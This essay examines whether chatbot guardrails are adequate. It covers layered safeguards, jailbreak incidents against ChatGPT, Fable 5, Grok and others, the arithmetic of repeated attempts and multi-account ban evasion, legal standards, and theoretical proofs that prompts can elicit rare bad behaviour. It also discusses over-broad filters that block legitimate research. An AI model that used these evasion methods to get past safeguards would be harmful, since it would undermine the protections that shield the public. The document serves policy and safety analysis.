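# Are the guardrails on current large language models adequate?

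## What guardrails are and what they are meant to stop

Companies that run chatbots on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, set the chatbots up to refuse requests for harmful material. But testers keep getting such material out of them. Does that make the guardrails inadequate, or just imperfect?

A large language model is a neural network that a developer trains on an enormous amount of text until it can plausibly continue almost any passage, and then trains further to answer questions and follow instructions. Some of that text contains dangerous knowledge, which the model learns too. Developers can remove some of it before training, but the datasets are so large that they cannot be sure of catching it all, so they add guardrails. A guardrail, or safeguard, is any measure that aims to stop a language model system from giving harmful output. Guardrails range from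 training methods to account closures. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a system to give output its guardrails should have blocked.

Nobody seriously claims that jailbreaks have gone away. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), wrote that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, and traced the trouble to the difficulty such systems have in telling a harmless request from a malicious one. (AI agents that do damage when no user has asked for it are a separate problem, with separate safeguards.)

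### One request, layer by layer

A person with an ordinary account might ask a hosted chatbot, one that runs on the company's own servers, for help making a toxin.

Developers build the first guardrail into the model during training. People rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they rate well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers also devise their own attacks and train the model to resist them. After this refusal training, the model will usually decline harmful requests without help from other guardrails. It responds to the text it is given, which is the current conversation plus any standing instructions from the chatbot's operator. Only the developer decides what goes into the training, and its effects stay in the model wherever the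 model runs.

The developer can then put filters around the model. Most are classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort text into allowed and disallowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair built at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers wrote down which content is harmful and which is acceptable (the "constitution") and used it to generate training examples. The input classifier checks the user's message, and the output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it, so the system can cut the reply off partway. The output classifier can catch harmful replies to innocently phrased questions, and the input classifier helps to catch users who are trying to get something past the output classifier.

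The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published alongside its flagship model, describes a longer chain of checks. A fast classifier scans every conversation and checks only whether the subject is biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. If it is, the text goes to a "safety reasoner", a slower model that OpenAI trained to classify replies by type of threat and block the high-risk ones. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. If their pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the reply until a separate check clears it or confirms the harm.

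Guardrails can redirect a risky request instead of refusing it. Anthropic's Fable 5 sends such requests to a weaker model, which at its launch in June 2026 was Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete them.

If the person gets an answer about the toxin anyway, the developer can still find out afterwards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that offline monitoring, which runs later over stored conversations, can catch more than a filter that runs during the conversation, because it doesn't have to be fast or use little computing power. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for them, so that it can retrain its filters when one turns up.

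Monitoring over a longer period can also detect a harmful project that a user has split into steps that each look acceptable, which no check on a single message can do. OpenAI's threat model, its statement of who might attack and how, includes users who spread such steps over several sessions, accounts and products. When an account crosses a set level of risk, OpenAI escalates it for deeper automated review, and in certain cases a person looks at it. The company may then watch the account more closely or move it to a stricter configuration in which the model refuses a wider range of requests. In more serious cases, it suspends or bans the user.

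Who carries out that review, and what they can look at, depends on the product. Many people use a model through another company's app, built on the developer's API (the service that lets other companies use the model in their own software). OpenAI lets those companies attach an identifier to each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole app. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September 2026, Anthropic announced a scheme under which business customers keep the conversation data on cloud storage they control and, by default, carry out any human review themselves.

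The last layer controls who can use a more permissive configuration, which Anthropic and OpenAI each keep for people they have vetted, chiefly security researchers and life scientists. Anthropic's 2025 process looked at whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with company policy and how well it protected its own information. OpenAI's programmes loosen restrictions only on narrow kinds of help, and keep both the monitoring and the block on the most dangerous requests. People with ordinary accounts get the standard filters.

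In a layered defence like this, harm occurs only if every layer fails. How much protection the layers add depends on whether they fail on the same requests. If a filter and the model's own training each independently missed one harmful request in ten, both would miss about one in a hundred, but if the same trick fooled both, they would still miss one in ten. OpenAI says this is why it trains the model's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers. Separate training helps, but Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attackers got through several layers with attacks designed to break each one.

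### The model and the system

The model is the trained network. Customers use a system, or product, which combines the model with filters, monitoring, account rules and enforcement.

Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is open only to vetted users, are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Such safeguards can make a large difference to test results. Anthropic's system card for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026), reports that Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack). Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its filters detected the subject and passed the work to Opus 4.8.

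Reports of jailbreaks often fail to distinguish between the model's own refusals and the filters around it. OpenAI ran the main jailbreak tests in its Astra system card with the production filters off, and warned that they measure only one layer. A jailbreak that works in those tests may fail against ChatGPT. When a product refuses everything in a test, the result doesn't show whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request, and another company that builds on the same model may not have the same filter.

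Every guardrail except refusal training depends on the developer or another host running the model. Users can download the parameters (weights) of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where there is no filter or monitor unless they install one, and no account to suspend. The effects of refusal training are in the downloaded weights, but users can change those weights by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose. Researchers have tried to defend against this by making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo the unlearning. Removing dangerous topics from the original training text seems to hold up better, because it is hard to get a model to recall what it never learned. Bengio and colleagues still judge the whole field of protections for open-weight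 models immature.

People do strip these protections. According to the same report, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In late 2025 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a hosted system's guardrails can keep a given capability out of reach only for a limited time. Someone who stole a hosted model's weights could also strip its guardrails, which is why Anthropic counts the security of its weights among the things its safeguards depend on.

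### What the guardrails are meant to stop

"Harmful output" covers everything from weapons advice to insults. It can be usefully sorted by how much damage a single failure can do.

Guardrails are meant, first, to keep models from helping with mass-casualty weapons and serious cyberattacks. The weapons are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). OpenAI plans against cyberattacks on industrial control systems, self-spreading exploits for widely used software, and break-ins to the financial system that cause billions in losses. Few users want to do any of this, but one who succeeded could hurt a very large number of people.

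A second group includes help with violence, fraud and sexual abuse material. Each failure typically harms one person or a few, and the total harm depends on how often failures happen.

The third group is self-harm advice and harassment. Self-harm cases often involve no attacker. The person at risk is the user, who may not be trying to get around the guardrails, and GAO counts even a system's failure to discourage an interest in self-harm as harmful content. OpenAI notes that in the hard cases no single message reveals the danger. This group comes last because the order is based on how many people one bad answer can reach, not on how grave it is for the person who gets it. Bad answers may also be far more common here than in the other groups.

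Developers concentrate their strongest filters on the first group. When Anthropic switched on its classifiers in May 2025, it described their target as "a narrow class of harmful CBRN information". OpenAI's two-stage monitor covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. OpenAI uses a different tool for conversations about self-harm and violence, which combines warning signs from separate conversations. Narrow filters cost less and annoy users less. Anthropic also thinks few people will have a reason to learn how to break them, because they block only a few things.

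This concentration also shapes which jailbreaks developers worry about. Anthropic expects that a novice trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so they would need a universal jailbreak, a single reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The exact definition varies between studies. Anthropic's threat model requires detailed and accurate answers to the majority of questions in a domain, while its public jailbreaking contest required answers to all eight questions on a list. The company concedes that it offers less protection where a small amount of guidance would be enough. That is the case for most of the second and third groups, since even one fraudulent letter is usable.

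A model, or the full system built around it, can resist misuse well in one domain and poorly in another. On a set of attack prompts that OpenAI built to get past its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra, refused 59% of the cyber requests and 5.8% of the high-risk biology ones. Ordinary users do not write prompts like these, and the production filters were off, so the figures don't measure how often the product failed. They do show that a good result on hacking is weak evidence of a good result on biology. Filters also differ between models from the same company. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5.5 broad biology filters that also restrict some legitimate research, and gives the less capable Sonnet 5.5, released the same month, a narrower set (Anthropic, 2026).

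### Why blocking more also blocks legitimate requests

If filters work, a developer could simply make them stricter. The obstacle is the false refusal, the refusal or blocking of a legitimate request.

A classifier in effect gives each text a score, and the developer chooses the score at which the system blocks. Lowering this threshold stops more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones, because the two overlap. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives examples from medicine: scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on the toxic parts of snake venom. Knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses is called dual-use. Someone with bad intentions can also present their project as ordinary research.

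Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, knowing this would also block students and patients, because the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. Two months later it had rewritten the rules behind the classifier and retrained it, and biology blocks fell by about 85% in its tests. Meanwhile, customers had noticed the blocks. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned users in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

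A better classifier improves the trade-off, as Anthropic's second version did, but no filter on text can separate a vaccine researcher from a would-be poisoner when both type the same sentence. The sentence doesn't show who they are or what they will do with the answer. Access programmes address this by vetting users. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit under the standard configuration and 92% under the one for vetted defenders, who use such exploits to check whether a flaw is real. But vetting restricts who can use a model, and attackers can try to steal trusted accounts. In September 2026, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

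## The two arguments, and what "adequate" could mean

People who call today's guardrails grossly insufficient usually argue that there are many different ways past them, that closing one leaves the others open, that an attacker needs only one, and that the possible harm is grave. The New York Times made most of this case in a May 2026 report, which The Spokesman-Review also ran as *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*. AI companies and some independent analysts reply that an exploit shows only that a guardrail can fail, not how often or for whom it fails, whether another layer would have caught the attack, or how much harm resulted.

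The two sides agree on many of the facts. Much of their disagreement is about what a guardrail must achieve to count as adequate.

### The case for gross insufficiency

The evidence is strongest for the claim that guardrails can be bypassed in many ways. Researchers in Italy got past the guardrails of 31 AI systems by changing the literary style of their requests, and one of them, Piercosma Bisconti of Dexai, told the Times that nearly any style would work. GAO mentions researchers who claimed to have bypassed a new system's safeguards one day after its release. In 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 attacking six models. With prompts that asked for misinformation, they succeeded every time against models from Meta and DeepSeek and more than 80% of the time against models from Google and OpenAI. Those models are now old, and developers put their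 strongest filters on other kinds of content.

The claim that blocking one attack leaves others open is nearly as old as the chatbots. When researchers bypassed the safety controls of several chatbots in July 2023, Aviv Ovadya, an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said the result showed "the brittleness of the defenses" (Berkman Klein Center's *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots* (2023)).

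Mindgard is a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. Its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) reports that in January the company found it could get ChatGPT to generate sexualised images of both invented and real people. Mindgard told OpenAI that month and published its findings in February. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the researchers later showed the BBC a new image of the same kind, which they had made using a different method.

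In May, Mindgard reported a separate problem to OpenAI. A simple prompt led ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.4, to produce gory and sexualised pictures of adults. Mindgard received an automated reply, according to a June 2026 BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got round the block. OpenAI added more safeguards after the BBC contacted it, but with further small changes the prompt still produced disturbing images.

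OpenAI told the BBC that it has several layers of image protection and combines automated checks with human review. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, describes protections built on the same foundations as before, with some added for new risks. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence and was not involved in Mindgard's work, called the contest "a game of cat and mouse". The case is good evidence that a developer can patch one prompt and miss similar ones. It doesn't show how often ordinary users see such images.

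Patching also depends on the developer hearing about the problem. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, most AI labs exclude jailbreaks from the programmes through which outsiders report security flaws. Some people who find a jailbreak keep it secret so they can continue using it.

A defender has to block every route around the guardrails, because an attacker needs only one. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also runs the AI security company Gray Swan, told the Times, "Determined individuals can bypass them, sometimes without significant effort." Attackers can also choose which system to attack. If ChatGPT or Claude refuses a request, they can download an open-weight model and strip its guardrails. Noam Schwartz, head of the security company Alice, says this can now be done from a phone. But a single bypass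 is enough only if it gives attackers what they want.

The usual evidence for the gravity of the harm comes from biology. The Times reports that chatbots have told biosecurity experts how to release deadly pathogens and maximise casualties. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests in which Cisco's researchers got biological weapon information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. The attacks succeeded up to 88% of the time, and no model was fully resistant. An attack success rate doesn't measure whether the information would have helped anybody build a weapon.

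The four claims need to be true of the same system and the same kind of harm. An easy bypass for misinformation and a frightening but difficult one for pathogens do not show that there is an easy bypass for pathogens. Cisco's biology tests come closest to showing that. Even if all four claims hold, they establish that a determined attacker will probably get some harmful output, which is roughly what Fredrikson claims. Calling the guardrails "grossly insufficient" also requires a view of how much a product should protect the public.

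### The reply

The reply had its most public test in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the model off for everyone.

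Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* came out the same day. The company argued that a narrow jailbreak does not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same rule across the industry would stop essentially all new releases. It suspected that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, a view with some theoretical support. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to develop, leave only narrow ones easy, and catch successful attacks quickly through monitoring. For this monitoring, it had begun to require that customer data be kept for 30 days, which it said had damaged goodwill with customers.

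Anthropic also disputed the harm. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into minor (unlocking only requests that the filters block out of extra caution), narrow harmful (unlocking one dangerous behaviour) and universal. It classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor.

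Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it received some outside support. Anthropic had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had found the flaws by asking what a normal defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). White House AI adviser David Sacks gave a different account. He said that a "highly credible" partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive had refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)).

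Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Washington think tank CNAS, made a version of the reply without Anthropic's stake in it. In CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) he treats jailbreaks as a permanent feature of machine learning and argues that governments should respond to the risk a particular jailbreak poses. He would ask:

- whether it works on one request or many
- whether it works for a single message, a conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself
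- how dangerous the unlocked material is
- how many people can obtain or reproduce the method.

Hayum takes the problem seriously. He notes that within hours the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had a jailbreak of Fable 5 that worked on single messages.

The argument from layers is harder to assess. "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others," Anthropic's spokesperson Paruul Maheshwary told the Times. Monitoring did reveal that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies, but only after the model had given them help it should have refused. A layer that works afterwards can end a long campaign, but it can't undo the help already given.

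The reply is right that one exploit doesn't prove a product has failed, but that doesn't show the product is adequate. When a developer asks critics how often its guardrails fail, it usually has the only records that could be used to find out, and those records leave out any misuse its monitoring missed.

### How far repeated tries get an attacker

Some arithmetic helps to show when each argument holds. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and assume that attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is then

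1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. A guardrail that stops 99% of attempts will therefore probably fail at least once against someone who makes 100.

Some measured values are close to the invented 1%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, gives the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. In November 2026, for attacks seeking help with chemical weapons, the figure was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries on Astra and about 12 on Neon. Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse also weakened under sustained pressure in the tracker's tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

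Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose the average is 1% because one prompt in a hundred always works and the rest never do. Someone who picks a prompt at random and repeats it a hundred times still has only a 1% chance. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts. A case from July 2026 shows how hard it is to estimate *p* from a few tries. Mindgard had found a prompt that got sexual and violent images from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok refused repeatedly. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed (Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026)). Both observations are consistent with a small *p*, but estimating it would require a count of the attempts.

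The formula also assumes that failure costs the attacker nothing. Suppose instead that each failed attempt carries a 5% chance of a ban. On any one attempt, the attacker succeeds with a chance of 1%, loses the account with a chance of 4.95% (5% of the 99% that fail), and otherwise tries again. The chance that success comes before the ban is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495) ≈ 17%

So a fairly weak threat of a ban cuts the attacker's chance of success from near certainty with unlimited tries to about one in six. With ten accounts, though, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.832^10, or about 84%.

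That last figure assumes that each account is banned independently, that the odds are the same on every account, and that the developer doesn't notice that one person owns all ten. If the developer does notice and closes all ten at the first ban, the figure falls back to 17%. On these numbers, raising the chance of a ban from 5% to 50% per failed attempt, without linking the accounts, would help about as much, bringing the ten-account figure down to about 18%.

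The number of answers an attacker needs also matters. On the original assumptions, each success takes about 100 attempts and five banned accounts on average. A fraudster who wants one letter may well accept that. Someone who needs 30 answers, and has to find a new way in for each, would use about 3,000 attempts and 150 accounts. A universal jailbreak ends the search after the first success, and if the finder publishes it, other people can skip the search too. The "only one way in" claim is therefore strong where one answer is enough to do the damage or a universal jailbreak exists, and much weaker for a long project that needs many separate bypasses.

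All of this concerns one determined attacker. The total harm also depends on how many such people there are and what they do with the answers.

### Five standards of adequacy

**No failures.** On this standard, any working jailbreak shows that the guardrails are inadequate. The government's order in June came close to such a rule, as Anthropic understood it. Supporters of the standard can argue that a single failure might help to kill thousands of people. But every current system fails the standard, so it can't distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. Anyone who holds it consistently has to oppose the release of any model capable of serious harm.

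"Adequate" could mean that a guardrail can be broken, but **only with more resources than a stated attacker has**. Anthropic applied a loose version of this standard to its 2025 biology safeguards, which had to make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its model. That wording leaves open how persistent the attempts may be. A usable version specifies the attacker, the budget and the aim.

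*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reports what it would cost to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, which almost anyone could afford. The testers could not reliably jailbreak Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so doing so would have taken more than they tried, but the result doesn't show how much more. These costs can also collapse overnight, because other people can copy a jailbreak from a forum for free, even if the first person to find it paid a great deal.

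**No material uplift.** Uplift is how much more harm a person can do with the system than with other means, such as a web search or another company's model. Anthropic relied on this standard when it reran Amazon's findings on weaker models. In its draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic scores capability gain, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery, but if the capability gain is zero, it classes the finding as informational and scores nothing further.

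The draft illustrates the point with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated severe. Today the same model behaviour would rate zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI developers, proposed its own jailbreak ratings, modelled on the scores that security teams give to software flaws (Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*).

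This standard accounts for consequences, unlike the no-failures rule. But it makes the adequacy of one company's guardrails depend on what its competitors release. If a careless developer releases a capable model with weak guardrails, jailbreaks of other companies' models provide less uplift. The standard also suits some harms better than others, since a sexual image of a real person injures that person whether or not another program could have made it.

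**Parity with the best current practice.** A developer meets this standard if its guardrails are as good as the best in the industry. The standard is achievable because at least one developer already meets it, and FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards uses only defences that other developers already run. Comparing developers also shows which ones are behind. Against the two weakest models in FAR.AI's comparison, the testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks, and against the two strongest they found none (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*). But parity can't establish whether the best guardrails are good enough, since all developers would pass if they were equally bad.

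**Risk below an accepted level, weighed against false refusals.** This standard covers the most considerations and is the hardest to apply. Suppose ten people a year seriously try to get help with a mass-casualty attack, one in five of them gets usable help, and one in a thousand of those helped goes on to cause an attack that the help made possible. The expected number of attacks is 10 × 0.2 × 0.001, or 0.002 a year, about one every 500 years. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are very uncertain. The guardrail controls only one of these factors, the success rate. Halving it halves the risk, but whether the result is acceptable also depends on the other factors and on the level of risk people will accept. One way to present the result is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below such a level.

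Stronger guardrails can also block legitimate work. In spring 2026 the security company LayerX found that a few plain sentences could get Claude to attack a computer network, and told Anthropic. Weeks later the loophole was still open. Closing it might have stopped some hackers, but also companies testing their own defences. LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, predicts that a large number of attacks will force developers to think again. Both positions weigh the harm from misuse against the harm from blocking legitimate work.

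Nobody has settled who should weigh risk against benefit. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists acceptable trade-offs between the two among the questions still open, and calls for public discussion of them. One reason not to leave the answer to developers alone is GAO's finding that their incentives mainly favour better performance over security.

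### What the law asks for

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. A signatory has to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if the model's risks stay within the limit. Its safeguards have to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew mainly on this chapter to write an example of the document a developer might produce. In it, the developer identifies risks, analyses them and then decides whether to accept them.

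The Code therefore requires risk to be below an accepted level, not zero failures, and the word "sufficiently" makes how hard an attack is relevant. The developer proposes the acceptable level, though the EU's AI Office can question it. Every signatory has to consider four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Mindgard's gory pictures don't fit easily under any of them.

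US product liability is mostly state law, and people who have been harmed enforce it through lawsuits. A negligence claim depends on whether the company took reasonable care, roughly the precautions a sensible company would take given how likely and serious the harm was and what the precautions would cost. A design defect claim concerns the product itself. In many states, the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. In some states, courts consider instead, or as well, whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

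These tests combine parity with the weighing of risks and costs. A competitor's better filter is evidence that a safer design was available. But a company can't escape liability just by doing what everyone else does, because a court may find the whole industry careless. The law also doesn't require companies to make products that nobody can misuse.

Courts are still working out how all this applies to chatbots, including when software counts as a product and when a criminal's own decision to cause harm relieves the developer of responsibility. Fair Observer's *No Guardrails in the Ocean, No Safeguards for AI* describes several lawsuits over ChatGPT-4o. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI skipped safety checks to release the model ahead of Google, and that the model encouraged users who spoke of suicide. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, argues that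 courts face greater uncertainty over liability because there is no agreed set of safeguards for each level of danger. A demonstration of a jailbreak, such as Amazon's or Mindgard's, doesn't normally give anyone a product liability claim, because someone must have been harmed.

### The same facts under each standard

The Amazon and Mindgard findings were both real bypasses of widely used products. The table's assessment of each is based on what was public in the summer of 2026.

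| Standard | Fable 5 and the Amazon finding | ChatGPT images and the Mindgard finding |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | Fails | Fails |
| Attack cost beyond a stated attacker's means | Passes against a novice who needs a universal jailbreak, since testers had found none in thousands of hours. Fails against anyone who wants only what Amazon got | Fails even against a casual user, since small changes to a simple prompt were enough |
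| No material uplift | Passes, if Anthropic's tests on weaker models are right | The standard fits badly, because the harm doesn't depend on what other tools can make |
| Parity with the best current practice | Passes on FAR.AI's July comparison, made after Anthropic had strengthened the filters | Unknown without a like-for-like test of image generators |
| Risk below an accepted level | Unknown, because the government and Anthropic had agreed no level | Unknown, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often users get such images |

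The two standards also lead to different judgments of Anthropic's repair of Fable 5. The government lifted its order on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Judged by the number of failures, the repair is a clear improvement. But if Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, then under the uplift standard the repair added almost no safety while subjecting programmers to more false refusals.

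## Theory: whether any guardrail can block every route

Since 2023, researchers have published several proofs that certain kinds of guardrail must have gaps. Each proof relies on particular assumptions, and real systems fit some of those assumptions better than others.

### Why there are so many ways in

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two features of how developers train models.

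One reason guardrails fail is known as competing objectives. A developer trains the same network to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can word a request so that refusing it would go against the other two, and the model may then comply. A larger model or more data won't remove the conflict, because it is part of the training method. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the model for good ratings and penalises it for moving too far from how it behaved before this training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) works out the best possible trade-off between those two aims, and finds that a simple existing method, generating several answers and keeping the best-rated, already comes close to it. That result is about average ratings, so it doesn't show what an attacker can achieve.

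The other feature is mismatched generalisation. A model's safety training covers far fewer subjects, languages and formats than its original training text, so the model can understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. GPT-4 answered some disguised requests that the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't understand, so in this respect the more capable model was easier to attack.

To test the explanation, Wei and colleagues designed attacks around each feature. They tried 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were leading models in spring 2023, using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' safety tests. When asked directly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude none. But each model answered every request under at least one of the attacks. On a larger set of 317 requests, at least one of the three best methods succeeded for 96% of requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.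 The researchers counted an answer as a success if it was on topic, whether or not it was accurate.

Claude's results also show the limits of patching. Anthropic had apparently trained it against harmful role play, and it refused nearly all the role-play attacks, but other methods still worked. The most effective attacks combined several simple techniques. Thirty techniques make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Even if most of those are useless, a developer can't train against each one. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that combined attacks provide further evidence for mismatched generalisation.

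The explanation is plausible but not proven. Companies keep the details of their training secret, so Wei and colleagues could test it only from outside. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls it a "prominent hypothesis" and describes the reasons for particular failures as poorly understood. We also can't use the explanation to determine how many routes remain open after a company adds filters and monitoring.

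### Rare behaviour that a prompt can make likely

If refusal training makes a harmful behaviour very rare, is that enough? Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions it is not. They describe a model's output as a mixture of two parts:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the part that behaves badly, P₊ is the part that behaves well, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Refusal training makes α small. But a language model adapts to the text it is given, so a prompt much more typical of P₋ than of P₊ shifts the weight towards P₋.

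How fast it shifts depends on β, the least amount by which the two parts differ per sentence. (Wolf and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) Roughly speaking, each well-chosen sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by *e*^β. It follows that some prompt can make the model behave almost as badly as P₋ would alone, to within a margin ε, and that it needs no more than about this many sentences:

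(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Because the formula uses the logarithm of 1/α, the number of sentences an attacker needs grows slowly as the bad behaviour becomes rarer. From experiments on Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that log 1/α could be between 18 and 30, and β between 5 and 20. With β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives 4.3 sentences when log 1/α is 18 and 6.7 when it is 30. The bad behaviour is about 160,000 times rarer in the second case, but the attacker needs only 2.4 more sentences.

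Other precautions make the attacker write a longer prompt, but they don't change the conclusion. If the operator adds standing instructions to behave well, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the attacker also has to write more because the model's own refusals push it back towards good behaviour. Generating 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds about 0.9 of a sentence to the required prompt when β is 5.

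Wolf and colleagues then tried prompts of this kind on a safety-trained Llama 2 model, which began to misbehave after about three sentences, close to what their estimates implied. The behaviours they tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are very different from giving weapons advice. They also conjectured, based on hints in their results, that safety training lowers α but raises β, which would make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

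The proof requires the bad part of the model to stay distinct from the good part however long the prompt gets. Nobody can extract such a part from a real model to check this, and the experiments used specially trained stand-ins instead. The proof guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad, whereas useful help with a weapon would run to many pages. It also covers only the model itself, without filters or account bans.

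Finally, the proof needs α to be greater than zero, which adds a theoretical reason to remove dangerous material from the original training text.

### Judging a text by what it means

A filter is supposed to catch what the model fails to refuse. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued that no filter can do this perfectly if it has to judge texts by their meaning.

The argument begins with computer programs, which chatbots often write. Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, applies to properties of what a program does when it runs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine whether every program has it. Behaving like malware is such a property, so no filter can identify it correctly every time.

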